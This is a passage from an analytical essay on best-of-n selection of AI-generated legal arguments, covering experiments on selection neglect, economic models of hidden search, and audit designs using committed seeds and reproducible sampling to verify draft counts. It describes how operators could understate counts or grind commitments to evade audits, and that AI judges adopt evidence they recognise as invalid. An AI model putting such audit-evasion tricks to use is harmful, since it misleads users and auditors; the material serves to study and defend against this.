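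Part of that 14-point excess was reasonable, because a minority of senders chose not to mislead. When the urn was yellow, they often showed poor letters although they had better ones. They made up 9% of senders in the sessions with three letters from ten balls and 17% in those with three from fifty. This cost them money. With three letters from ten balls, they averaged 32 points a round, against 60 for senders who always showed their best. Their choice made an A more trustworthy, and the regression Farina and colleagues fitted implies that the right guess after an A from fifty balls was about 55%. Best-of-n software always shows the top-scoring draft, so the borrower should use the harsher calculation.

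The regression compares messages of equal quality, counting an A as 4 points and a D as 1. The table shows how many percentage points receivers lowered their guesses by, compared with sessions in which the sender could show every ball. The fourth column gives the reduction that would have been right for the senders' actual behavior.

| Letters the sender could show | Balls (n) | Actual reduction | Correct reduction | Share of the correct reduction |
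|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 64% |
| 1 | 50 | 17.0 | 25.8 | 66% |
| 3 | 10 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 80% |
| 3 | 50 | 28.2 | 43.1 | 65% |

Receivers seem to have responded more to whether there was selection than to how much there was. With three letters, they should have made a further reduction of 12 points when the number of balls rose from ten to fifty, but they made one of about 3. The sampling error on that difference is several points, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the same pattern holds for arguments, the borrower may treat "best of 100" much like "best of 10".

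The guesses were noisy as well as too high. With three letters from fifty balls, a perfectly reasoning receiver's guesses could have had a correlation of 0.39 with the truth, but the actual correlation was 0.15. Subtracting a fixed amount from every guess would correct the average overestimate but would not reduce the noise.

These results come from the last 15 rounds. By then, players had completed at least 15 rounds in which they learned the urn's color and saw every letter the sender had. In many sessions, receivers grew more skeptical and senders more selective with experience. A borrower who reads one argument about one contract doesn't get that practice.

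A judge who discounts too little can lose nearly all the benefit of selection. In the bell-curve example, with the best of twenty drafts, the borrower decides correctly 84% of the time if she raises her bar from 0.5 to 2.28. If she raises it only two-thirds of the way, to 1.69, she accepts 61% of wrong readings and is right about 70% of the time, hardly better than with a single draft.

### Evidence people can't see

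One explanation for the shortfall is selection neglect, treating selected evidence as if it had been drawn at random. Farina and colleagues show that their results fit a mixture of people who take the letters at face value and people who reason correctly. For an A from fifty balls, the average would be 64% if a third of receivers took the letter at face value and said 82%, and the rest reasoned correctly and said 55%.

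*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) found direct evidence of two such groups. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that agreed with this guess, adding others only when needed to show at least three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

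In one task, a participant who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so they were 70 on average, and the best estimate was (520 + 140) / 6 = 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120. A control group also saw a 70 for each missing number, and their median answer was 110.

Across all tasks, the average participant's answer was about halfway between the correct answer and the average of the visible numbers. But few people consistently made a partial correction. Among those who used a stable method, 87% either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers.

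Many participants apparently never thought about the missing numbers. A one-line hint to pay attention to the balls they couldn't see reduced average neglect from 50% to 30% of the full error. Lack of skill explains little of the neglect, since almost 80% of participants could work out the average of numbers above or below 100 when Enke asked them directly. Six practice tasks with feedback on the true answer made no difference.

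Harder averaging made people neglect the missing numbers more, even when correcting for them was no harder. In one comparison, every missing number was 70, and participants who saw 150, 104, 148 and 114 neglected them more than participants who saw four 130s. Following a legal argument is harder than averaging four numbers, so it probably leaves the borrower even less attention for the drafts she can't see.

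### Deciding whether to accept

The borrower has to accept or reject, rather than guess a probability. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) tested that kind of decision with a simplified drug trial. Each project had two bins, each equally likely to be worth 50 points or nothing. A researcher, who wanted approval, chose which bin to reveal. An evaluator then either took the project or kept a fixed sum.

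In the first part of the experiment, the researcher blindly chose a bin to reveal. In the second, the researcher had already seen one bin and could reveal it if it was good or switch to the other if it was bad, which amounts to showing the better of the two. A good bin then means the project is worth 67 points on average, down from 75 in the first part, and a bad bin means both are bad and the project is worth nothing.

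The most revealing case is when the evaluator saw a bad bin and could keep 10 points by refusing the project. If the researcher had chosen the bin blindly, the project was still worth 25 points on average, so the evaluator should take it. If the researcher had selected the bin, she should always refuse. When a computer played the researcher by a fixed rule, evaluators took the project 88% of the time after a blind choice and 37% of the time after a selective one. They understood that a poor result from a selective researcher is bad news, but more than a third of the time they still gave up 10 points for something worthless. The borrower would make the same mistake by accepting a mediocre argument that was the best of fifty.

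In another case, Degan and colleagues let evaluators keep 70 points instead of taking a project, so they should have taken one with a good bin only if the researcher chose blindly. They still took it 46% of the time when the researcher selected, whether the researcher was a person or a computer. This mistake lost them only about three points on average, though, and many evaluators had refused the same gamble when it was favorable, so some of the 46% is ordinary indecision. Each version had only 18 evaluators, and the part with selection always came second.

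### Labels that reveal a motive

A label can also warn readers about selection without giving a number. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalog in which a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". When a chatbot tried to steer people toward the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top. When the researchers told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one.

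The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are consistent with a true effect anywhere from no reduction to about 12 points. Many people also failed to connect the label with the chatbot's behavior. When participants were asked afterward which books the chatbot had favored, their accuracy was 35% with the label and 18% without it.

Ignoring the label may have been sensible, because a sponsored book can still be good, whereas a wrong reading of clause 12 is wrong even if the borrower likes the argument. The label also didn't indicate how much less to trust the recommendation. The study therefore suggests that a general warning such as "selected for persuasiveness" would have little effect, but it doesn't measure the effect of a count.

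### AI judges

No published test seems to have measured whether an AI judge discounts correctly when told that an answer was the best of n. The closest evidence is about how AI judges respond to other instructions and to evidence they should distrust.

Zhou had several models judge the same 1,920 programs, sixteen per problem, once with a strict instruction and once with a lenient one. Whether a judge overrated or underrated the selected programs depended on the instruction rather than on how many were correct. On competition math answers, without any selection, the acceptance rate exceeded the share of correct answers by 14 points under the strict instruction and 29 points under the lenient one. Telling a judge that an argument is the "best of 16" might work like a strict instruction and make it reject more of everything, whereas the right discount barely lowers acceptance of an outstanding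 argument and can turn acceptance of a mediocre one into rejection.

Even a model that recognizes bad evidence may use it. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models candidate answers to logic problems. The models incorporated these answers 93–100% of the time, even after establishing that the answers were invalid. If spotting a definite error doesn't stop a model from using an answer, knowing that someone selected the answer may not either.

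In the 2026 study *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, models received scientific findings one at a time and estimated the probability that a hypothesis was true. They changed their estimates too much after each finding, and the order of the findings affected the estimates. But the leading models did rank true hypotheses above false ones. This is encouraging because software can correct a judge that ranks well but gives bad probabilities. It uses cases with known answers to convert the judge's scores into probabilities.

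### From urns to arguments

The urn experiment resembles best-of-n in the ways that matter to the formula. The sender always argues for red, the reader knows the count, and the sender picks from a set of independent draws. People probably fail to think about missing evidence in best-of-n too, since Enke found this failure even when the computer hid numbers at random.

But the receiver has a printed list of the urns' contents and so knows that an A is 4.5 times as common in the red urn. Nobody has told the borrower how often the AI can write a convincing argument for a wrong reading, and she may badly underestimate this if she judges by how hard it would be for her to write one. A letter's grade is also fixed, whereas an argument influences the borrower's judgment of how convincing it is.

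The sender's motive also differs. Receivers in the urn experiment knew that the sender profited from a high guess, but the borrower may think the assistant is working for her and read "best of 20" as a promise of quality. The count could then raise her confidence instead of merely lowering it too little. The two-thirds figure is therefore better read as what people achieve under favorable conditions than as a forecast for the borrower.

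None of these experiments gave people anything to check, but she can check the AI's quotations. If the label prompted her to do so, checking might matter more than the discount.

### Presenting the count

The simplest method is to print the number. Enke's hint suggests that the wording matters, so "The AI wrote 19 other arguments that you haven't seen" may work better than "best of 20". The label could also state a consequence, such as how often an AI with twenty attempts convinces people like the judge of a wrong reading. The judge wouldn't have to work this out herself, and the label would help if people hardly distinguish ten attempts from fifty. Nobody appears to have tested either wording on arguments.

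A second method is to show the judge a randomly chosen discarded draft alongside the selected one. In the urn experiment, when there were fifty balls, an A from the sender left the probability of red at 50%. If the receiver had also seen one of the other 49 balls, chosen at random, the probability would have risen to 84% for an A or fallen to 18% for a D. Receivers also made smaller errors with letters that nobody had selected than they usually did with selected ones.

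For arguments, a discarded draft may add less. In the bell-curve example, a best-of-twenty argument with a score of 2 is 21% likely to be right. That probability falls to 16% if a random discarded draft scores 0, and rises to 33% if the draft scores 1. Showing the draft might mainly help by reminding the judge that other drafts exist. But it could also backfire, because a weak draft is evidence against the reading and yet may make the winner look better by comparison. The draft therefore has to be chosen at random, or a company could pick one that made the winner look better.

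Showing more of the best drafts is less reliable. When senders had ten balls, letting them show three letters instead of one raised the correlation between guesses and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62. When they had fifty, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A sender with fifty arguments to choose from could easily find three that are all misleading.

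The third method leaves the discount to software. The borrower rates the argument as if it were the only one, and the software combines her rating with the count and with ratings from cases that lawyers have already settled. People then judge only the evidence in front of them, which they did best in the experiments, without having to imagine what is missing. It also makes the discount depend on the quality of the argument, as the likelihood ratio requires. Where someone has measured the ratings, this looks like the best of the three methods.

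The judge has to give her rating before she sees the count, or the discount may apply twice. Suppose she would rate an argument at 2.8 in the bell-curve example. As the best of twenty, it is 84% likely to be right. If she saw the count first and lowered her rating to 2 out of caution, the software would report 21%. She also needs a scale with several steps, because a bare "yes" after twenty attempts gives almost no information, however well the software handles it. Both conditions are easy to meet with an AI judge, because whoever runs it can leave the count out of the prompt and ask for a score.

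Getting a person to accept the result is still difficult. In an earlier version of Enke's experiment, participants saw what two others had concluded from the same numbers and could then change their own answers, but most kept them. A borrower who has just found an argument convincing may react the same way when a screen shows its probability as 21%. A bank or law firm could require a minimum probability before its staff act on an AI's argument, but nobody can impose such a rule on a baker reading her own loan agreement.

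## What reason is there to report the count truthfully?

There is very little reason to report the count truthfully if nobody can check it. A lower count means a smaller discount, so a company that profits when the borrower accepts the AI's reading of clause 12 gains by understating how many drafts the AI wrote. In the table, the AI wrote twenty drafts, their scores follow the earlier bell curves, and the borrower sets her bar so that she would accept 5% of wrong readings if the count she is told were true.

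| Reported count | Her bar | Wrong readings accepted | Right readings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (true) | 2.80 | 5% | 52% |
| 10 | 2.57 | 10% | 70% |
| 5 | 2.32 | 19% | 86% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 64% | 99.8% |

Understating the count raises acceptance of correct readings too, so even a company that sincerely trusts its AI is tempted to do it. If the borrower realizes this, she should ignore the label, because any company could print "best of 1". A company that really wrote only one draft then has no way to show that it is different. Some companies would tell the truth anyway, as some senders in the urn experiment did to their own disadvantage, but she can't tell which ones.

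The AI may not have access to the count. When an operator, the company whose software sends the requests and picks the winning draft, sends the same prompt twenty times, each run has no access to the others. If the borrower asked the model how many drafts it wrote, it could sincerely answer "one". The operator does know the count, so any duty to report it has to fall on the operator. An AI agent that manages its own search might also have the count, but its report would also need checking.

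### Why hidden tests hurt senders who hide nothing

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which the sender runs experiments instead of writing drafts. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who runs one experiment in public and can then run more in private, showing the judge only the results that help. The sender can hide results but can't fake them. Only the sender knows its capacity, the maximum number of private experiments it can run.

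In their example, the judge chooses between three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. For the borrower, these could be refusing the loan, taking a small one and taking a large one. She refuses if the probability that the cap covers everything is below one-third, takes the small loan if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and takes the large loan if it is above two-thirds.

Suppose the probability that the cap covers everything starts at 25%. The sender's best public test always passes if the cap does cover everything, and passes two-thirds of the time if it doesn't. A pass raises the probability to one-third, which is just enough for the small loan. The sender passes 75% of the time and earns 1.5 on average. A test that always revealed the truth would earn the sender 0.75 on average.

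Suppose half of all senders can also run a private test that shows whether the cap covers everything. After a pass, such a sender runs it. If the cap covers everything, the sender shows the result and the borrower takes the large loan. If not, the sender withholds the result, hoping to keep the small loan. A borrower who expects this knows that when she sees a pass and no further result, the probability that the cap covers everything is 20%, so she refuses. A sender with no private test, who has shown her everything, therefore loses the small loan too. Dai and colleagues prove that the sender can't average the full 1.5 in any equilibrium of this example, meaning any pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone.

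The problem disappears if the borrower knows exactly how many private tests the sender can run. If the limit is one, the sender can run a meaningless test, such as a coin flip, and show her the result, so she knows that it has hidden nothing. If the limit is twenty, it would show her twenty results. An AI service could do the same if everyone knew it was limited to twenty drafts per question and it showed all twenty requests, including any it had left blank. This would work only if the company couldn't exceed the limit or pass off deliberately weak drafts as its discards, so the count needs technical proof.

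The sender doesn't necessarily lose much when the judge is slightly unsure of its capacity. In the model, a loss is unavoidable when many different capacities are plausible and the sender could gain by showing more. If the judge can only accept or reject, the sender has nothing more to gain once she accepts, and it can do as well as if she knew its capacity. But that result depends on the first experiment being public, and the borrower doesn't see the AI write any of its drafts.

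Another rule could bar a company from showing a draft without also showing every earlier one. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a sender who must follow this rule but can still hide later results. In Lou's example, a professor wants a raise from a dean, who thinks the professor's research is 20% likely to be good. If the professor could run only one test, the best one would pass all good research and three-eighths of bad research. A pass would raise the probability to 40%, enough for a small raise. But the professor would then be tempted to run a second test in secret and reveal it only if favorable. To remove that temptation, the first test has to be strict enough to earn the big raise by itself, so it can pass only one-sixteenth of bad research. If an AI stops at its first success, the rule would reveal the count, since a company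 that showed the seventh draft would have to show the first six.

### When another attempt costs almost nothing

Hidden search is less of a problem when each attempt takes a lot of resources. In *Disclosure of research results*, Henry (2009) finds that a sender whose research effort is hidden has to do more research than if the judge could observe it, and then discloses everything. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) explain in *Strategic Private Experimentation* that Henry's sender decides in advance how much research to do, so the judge can work out that amount and treat any missing result as unfavorable. If the sender instead decides after each result whether to continue, the judge can work out the sender's plan but not how many attempts the sender made.

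Felgenhauer and Schulte analyze a sender of this second kind. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, each attempt has a seven in eight chance of producing an argument for the correct side, and the sender loses a quarter of the value of acceptance with each attempt. If the judge accepts after one favorable argument, the sender stops if the first attempt fails, because the failure suggests that the claim is false and that another attempt would probably fail too. The claims she accepts are 87.5% likely to be true. If she demands two favorable arguments, the sender still stops if the first attempt fails, but after a success it makes up to two more attempts to find the second argument. A false claim rarely yields two favorable arguments in so few attempts, so the claims she accepts are now 97% likely to be true.

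If an attempt costs only a hundredth of what acceptance is worth, the sender will keep looking for one favorable argument even when it is certain the claim is false, since it needs only eight attempts on average. One argument is then no evidence for the claim, and the judge would have to demand at least 13. If attempts are free and unlimited, no number of arguments can persuade a rational judge, because the sender could collect that many for any claim.

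At the earlier prices, an AI draft costs about 2 cents, including reading the contract. If 5% of drafts for a wrong reading would convince the borrower, the company needs twenty drafts on average to get a convincing one, which cost about 44 cents, or $4.40 with hidden reasoning. If her signature is worth $50 to the company, a draft would have to cost more than $2.50 before the company had reason to give up on a wrong reading. At 2 cents a draft, she would need to demand more than a hundred separate convincing arguments to discourage the company. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that persuasion becomes impossible when attempts are this cheap and the judge can consider only a few arguments.

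This conclusion is too pessimistic when an argument is conclusive and the borrower can check it, because earlier failed drafts don't weaken such an argument. The conclusion also assumes unlimited attempts. Dai and colleagues find that a small cost per experiment barely changes their results, so a sender with a known, limited capacity can still persuade.

Secrecy can even benefit the judge. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the sender design each experiment and find that private experiments persuade less often than public ones but inform the judge better. Herresthal (2020) identifies conditions under which the decision maker does better when testing is hidden, partly because a sender whose tests are visible may stop too early. In Henry's model, the extra research can benefit society, so requiring disclosure can do harm.

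These benefits depend on a suspicious judge, and real people may not be suspicious enough. In the drug-trial experiment, Degan and colleagues found that participants playing researchers always gained from being able to select evidence, although theory predicted they would sometimes lose.

### Assuming the largest possible count

The borrower could ignore the label and apply the discount for the most drafts the company could have written. The company would then gain nothing by understating the count. But the discount would be far too large for an honest company that wrote one draft. If she assumed twenty drafts, she would accept only 3.6% of that company's right readings, compared with 26% if she knew the true count. An argument with a score of 2 would seem 21% likely to be right when it is 82% likely.

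The honest company could respond by writing nineteen more drafts for about 40 cents, which would raise her acceptance of its right readings to 52%. If every company did this, her assumption would become correct. She might even benefit, since with normal noise the best of a known twenty is better evidence than a single draft. But the maximum number of drafts is hard to choose, because neither money nor time sets a limit near twenty. A company could generate about 4,500 drafts at once for $100.

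Dai and colleagues show that if the sender's capacity has no upper bound, there is an equilibrium in which the judge assumes the worst about anything the evidence leaves open. The sender then has to prove the truth outright, which earns it 0.75 instead of 1.5 in the loan example.

A milder approach is to assume a typical range of counts. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, consider a judge who starts at 50% and will adopt a product only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. The sender tests the product privately and may repeat a test several times, showing only the best result. If the judge knew the sender had tested once, a test that passed every good product and a third of bad ones would be enough to persuade the judge. If the number of attempts varies around an average of ten, the test must pass fewer than 5% of bad products. A pass on a single attempt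 makes the product 95% likely to be good, but the judge has to treat it as only 75% likely because most senders made more attempts.

On average, the sender in this model does as well as if it could commit to one public test, so uncertainty about the count needn't prevent persuasion. But this result requires that the sender can make its test stricter and that the judge knows how the number of attempts varies. The borrower doesn't know this about AI companies.

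A higher standard can also encourage cheating. Felgenhauer and Xu (2020), in *The Face Value of Arguments with and without Manipulation*, find that raising the threshold for persuasion makes a surprising result harder to find by experiment and may encourage the sender to fake one. An AI company that couldn't meet the borrower's standard with twenty sincere drafts might be less careful about removing invented court rulings.

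### Punishing understatement

A regulator could instead fine companies that it catches understating the count. Suppose again that an acceptance is worth $50. Reporting one draft instead of twenty raises acceptance of wrong readings from 5% to 64%, which is worth about $30 per wrong reading. If the regulator catches one false count in a thousand, each fine has to exceed about $30,000 to make lying unprofitable.

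A false count is hard to detect because the discarded drafts may exist only on the company's own servers. Even a legal duty to disclose the count may achieve little without enforcement. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 41% of 4,209 clinical trials due to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year. Those trials were much easier to trace than a discarded draft.

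Fines that are too small to stop all lying leave the label hard to interpret. In a model by the economist Kartik, senders who are penalized for lying still almost always exaggerate. However large the penalty, some senders with different information all make the most favorable claim. For AI companies, that claim would be "best of 1".

Effective enforcement can also make matters worse by making fraud more attractive than search. *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) gives an example in which a researcher's claim is equally likely to be true or false and each experiment is right 80% of the time. Publishing a true claim is worth 1 to the researcher and publishing a false one 0.7. Running an experiment reduces the researcher's payoff by 0.15, and faking a positive result reduces it by 0.75.

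Without a limit, the researcher runs up to four experiments and gives up if all of them fail. If a rule allows only one experiment, the researcher fakes a result when it fails. The claim still has a 20% chance of being true after one failure, so publishing it is worth 0.76 on average, just more than what the researcher loses by faking. A second failure would make the claim too doubtful for faking to be worthwhile, but the rule prevents the second experiment. If a true publication counts as 1 and a false one as −1, the rule lowers the average quality per project from 0.204 to 0, although one honestly reported experiment would have produced 0.3.

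An AI company that could no longer hide its discarded drafts might turn to methods that the count doesn't capture, such as training the model on customers' approval. Strict fines could also punish honest companies for miscounting, since it is debatable whether near-duplicates and ideas abandoned in hidden reasoning should count.

### Planting bait

Hidden tests could catch heavy searchers without access to records of their searches. *Screening p-Hackers* (Echenique and He, 2021) proposes such a test for p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses of a dataset and reports one that happens to work. The owner of the data randomly changes some entries before publishing the dataset and keeps the original secret. Some variables then match the outcome perfectly in the published version but not in the original. A researcher who proposes one of these baits fails the check against the original.

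In their example, the dataset has 100 observations and the owner flips 1% of the entries. A researcher who searches a huge number of variables for a perfect match has a 63.4% chance of picking a bait. A researcher who starts with two plausible causes has almost no chance of picking one, because the noise would have to change many entries to make the wrong cause look right. The method works even though searching is free, the case in which the other models give the most pessimistic results.

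An auditor could adapt this to AI arguments by sending a service test contracts that contain a false lead, such as a definition that seems to support the wrong reading but that a later page cancels. Suppose 2% of drafts use the lead, and the selector always picks such a draft when there is one. A service that writes one draft would submit a draft that uses the lead 2% of the time, compared with 33% for twenty drafts and 87% for a hundred. In fifty test contracts, an honest one-draft service would have only a 0.3% chance of using the lead five or more times, whereas a service that secretly wrote twenty drafts would almost certainly do so. Reliable detection would also make much smaller fines effective. Nobody appears to have tried this test on AI arguments.

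However, the test measures how often a service uses the false lead, which depends on more than the number of drafts. A model prone to error might use it in a third of its first drafts, and the auditor would then wrongly accuse an honest one-draft service of writing twenty. A service that wrote a hundred drafts but discarded any that relied on canceled definitions would pass. The auditor therefore needs to know how often single drafts from the same model and prompt use the false lead, which requires the operator's cooperation or a way to run the model independently.

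Baits also become less effective with repeated use. When Echenique and He let the owner repeatedly release noisy versions of the same data, p-hackers could compare the releases, and eventually adding noise was no longer worthwhile. An auditor could write new contracts for each test, but a company that learned to recognize the test contracts could write one draft for each of them and twenty for every other contract.

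## How could logged and reproducible sampling verify the count?

A company can leave drafts out of a log, so the log alone can't verify the count. An auditor can instead limit in advance which drafts the company may use, by supplying the random numbers for generating them and rejecting any draft that doesn't match. The company can still generate other drafts, but it can't pass them off as permitted ones. Most of the technology for this exists and adds little to the cost of running an AI. However, checking the drafts requires access to the model, which the borrower doesn't have.

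### What a log can't show

Suppose the company publishes a signed and dated log of five drafts for its reading of clause 12. Anyone can confirm that the five drafts exist and that the borrower saw one of them. But the log would look the same if the company had written twenty drafts and logged only five.

Cryptography can protect the entries in a log, but it can't ensure that the log is complete. The company can publish a commitment to each draft, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. Finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the company can't alter a logged draft later. But if the company never commits to a draft, the log won't show that the draft existed. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) accept the same limit in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. Their system, NoCherry, lets a company prove that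 it disclosed a random sample of the private data it had already committed to, but somebody else has to establish that this data is the whole dataset.

To prove that no other drafts exist, an auditor would have to watch every computer that could run the model. If the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, that includes any computer the company could rent.

### Fixing the seeds in advance

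The software that draws each token computes its random choices from a starting number called a seed. The same model, prompt, settings and seed should produce the same draft every time, so a list of twenty seeds determines twenty drafts before anybody has written them. An auditor can use this to limit the count:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the selector and n.
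2. The auditor supplies a fresh random number, R.
3. The company computes n seeds from R. Seed i is the fingerprint of R and i together, for i = 1 to n.
4. The company generates one draft from each seed, publishes fingerprints of all n drafts and shows the borrower the one that the selector picks.
5. The auditor regenerates that draft from its seed, and does the same for a random few of the others.
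6. The auditor reruns the selector on all n drafts to confirm the choice.

Nobody seems to have published this design as a whole. Its parts come mostly from research on auditing private data and on catching companies that secretly run a cheaper model than the one they sell.

Suppose the company commits to twenty drafts and then writes a thousand more from other seeds. Some of the extra drafts may be more convincing than any of the twenty, but none would pass step 5. The borrower can therefore use 20 in her discount without knowing how many drafts the company wrote altogether.

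The order of the first two steps matters because a company that knew R before committing to a prompt could change a comma in the prompt, get twenty new drafts from the same seeds, and repeat until it liked one of the drafts. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured a similar trick in a system that proves randomly chosen parts of a model's computation. When the system derived the choice of parts from the company's own commitment, a cheat could keep altering the commitment until the sample missed the fabricated part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2, a small model. Each attempt at the comma trick requires twenty drafts, which cost about 44 cents at the earlier prices, so a company could make more than a hundred attempts before spending the $50 that the borrower's signature was worth.

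Lim and Yong conclude that the random number must come from outside, after the commitment. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for many independent computers, the number is a fingerprint of all the participants' commitments. This method wouldn't be safe with a single company, which could compute the fingerprint privately before publishing anything.

The auditor could also leak R to the company in advance. NoCherry avoids relying on one auditor by using a public beacon, a network of organizations that jointly publish a new random value every three seconds. The company registers its commitment with several independent servers before the beacon publishes the value that determines the sample. The result is trustworthy if at least one of the required servers is honest and too few of the beacon's operators collude to predict its output. In local tests with the more reliable of two timing methods, half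 of the receipts arrived within 4.2 seconds. The beacon could also supply R, and a later value, published after the company has released its fingerprints, could determine which drafts to check.

The design can also handle an AI that stops at its first success. The company commits to a passing mark and works through the seeds in order. If the submitted draft comes from seed 7, the auditor generates the drafts from seeds 1 to 6 and confirms that the selector rejects all six. The company can't report a lower count, because it doesn't control the order.

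The seed also determines the hidden reasoning that precedes the answer, so the auditor can reproduce it and read any arguments the model tried there and abandoned.

Step 6 works only if software selects the draft, since nobody can rerun a person's choice. Without that step, n is still an upper limit on the count. But the company might have chosen a draft that it expected to work better on the borrower instead of the highest-scoring one, and then the formula for the best of n would not quite apply.

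### How many drafts to regenerate

The auditor always regenerates the winner, so the company can't raise the count by falsifying the other entries. It might still want to falsify them to make the discarded drafts look stronger. In the earlier example of twenty drafts with an average score of 0.3, replacing two weak drafts with ones that scored 2.5 points higher would raise the probability that the reading is right from 2% to 73%.

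Suppose that d of n logged entries are false and the auditor regenerates m entries at random. The chance of catching at least one false entry is

1 − C(n − d, m) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every entry the auditor picks is genuine. Because the winner gets its own check, n in this formula is 19 for a best-of-twenty argument and 99 for a best-of-100 argument.

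| Discarded drafts checked | 1 false entry | 2 false entries | 5 false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 19 | 26% | 47% | 83% |
| 10 of 19 | 53% | 79% | 99% |
| 5 of 99 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 of 99 | 10% | 19% | 42% |
| 50 of 99 | 51% | 76% | 97% |

Karamuk and colleagues point out that random checks are good at catching widespread manipulation but often miss a few bad items. Two false entries were enough to raise the figure from 2% to 73%, and five checks would miss them more than half the time.

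For a single contract, the auditor may as well regenerate all twenty drafts, since they cost so little. Sampling customers saves more than sampling drafts. If the company falsifies its records for one contract in ten, an auditor who fully checks 29 random contracts has a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The computing would cost about $13.

Frequent checks also make moderate fines effective. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if a cheat has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain. If the auditor checked one contract in ten, a $270 fine would therefore be enough to offset the $30 gained by understating the count. The fine would have to be $30,000 if only one false count in a thousand were caught.

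### Why the same seed can give a different draft

All these figures assume that a genuine draft matches its seed and a false one doesn't, but on real hardware a genuine draft can fail to match. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order in which a graphics chip (GPU) adds numbers depends on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling. The differences are usually harmless, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks and, as a result, the rest of the draft.

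*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. An auditor who required a rerun to match the logged text exactly would therefore accuse many honest companies.

Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids this by checking one token at a time. The auditor feeds the company's draft into a trusted copy of the model and checks which token the model would have generated at each position, given the seed and the draft's preceding text. A single mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. The auditor can process the whole draft in one pass, typically at three to five times as many tokens per second as generating it.

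Most modern software picks a token by adding random noise, computed from the seed, to the score the model gives each possible token. It then takes the token with the highest total. For token i, the total is

z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i),

where ℓ(i) is the model's score, g(i) is the noise and T is the temperature. Token-DiFR measures how far the total for the company's token falls below the highest total. The gap is zero if the auditor's copy picks the same token. It is usually small if rounding changed the pick, and often large if the company used another seed or model. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

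Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with about a million tokens for each setup. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated honest runs from runs of a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. It reliably detected a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens for the two smaller models. Less accurate storage of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Detection was harder for the largest model when the auditor had to accept results from several kinds of hardware, but this problem largely disappeared when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the company.

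The borrower's argument has about 400 tokens, near the minimum for detecting a wrong seed. Pooling all twenty drafts gives the auditor 8,000 tokens, but a test of the whole batch might miss one false draft. Testing each draft separately creates a multiple-testing problem, because a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine drafts would flag about six of the 580 drafts in 29 honest contracts. To accuse a company fairly, the auditor needs a stricter threshold or a second check of each flagged draft.

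Checks that ignore the seed can't verify the count. Karvonen and colleagues also describe fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which can expose a 4-bit model from two tokens. But these fingerprints only show that the model could have processed the text. If a company picked the best of a thousand drafts from the right model, that draft would still pass the check.

### Exact reruns and proofs

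Another solution is to remove the rounding differences. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) does this by running the model on one type of GPU with fixed software that always adds numbers in the same order. Across 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs, every output matched to the last bit. No outputs matched between an H100 and an older A100. Using this software made answers about 1.8% slower.

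The operator publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer, and anybody can challenge it for a limited time. A committee of verifiers then reruns the request inside secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a processor that hide data even from the machine's owner. If the answer doesn't match, the operator loses money it deposited in advance. Users have to trust the enclaves and assume that verifiers with at least two-thirds of the deposited money are honest.

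Alves and colleagues include the seed in the signed request, so a rerun proves that the seed produces that exact answer. But the contract company sends the request, so it could send twenty requests with different seeds and show the borrower one answer. Every record would still be correct. The exact match limits the count only if the seed comes from R.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that keeps the model's weights secret. The company commits to its model and, with each answer, to the scores it used to pick the tokens. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. The proof confirms that the answer follows from the logged scores and measures how far those scores are from what the full-precision model would give.

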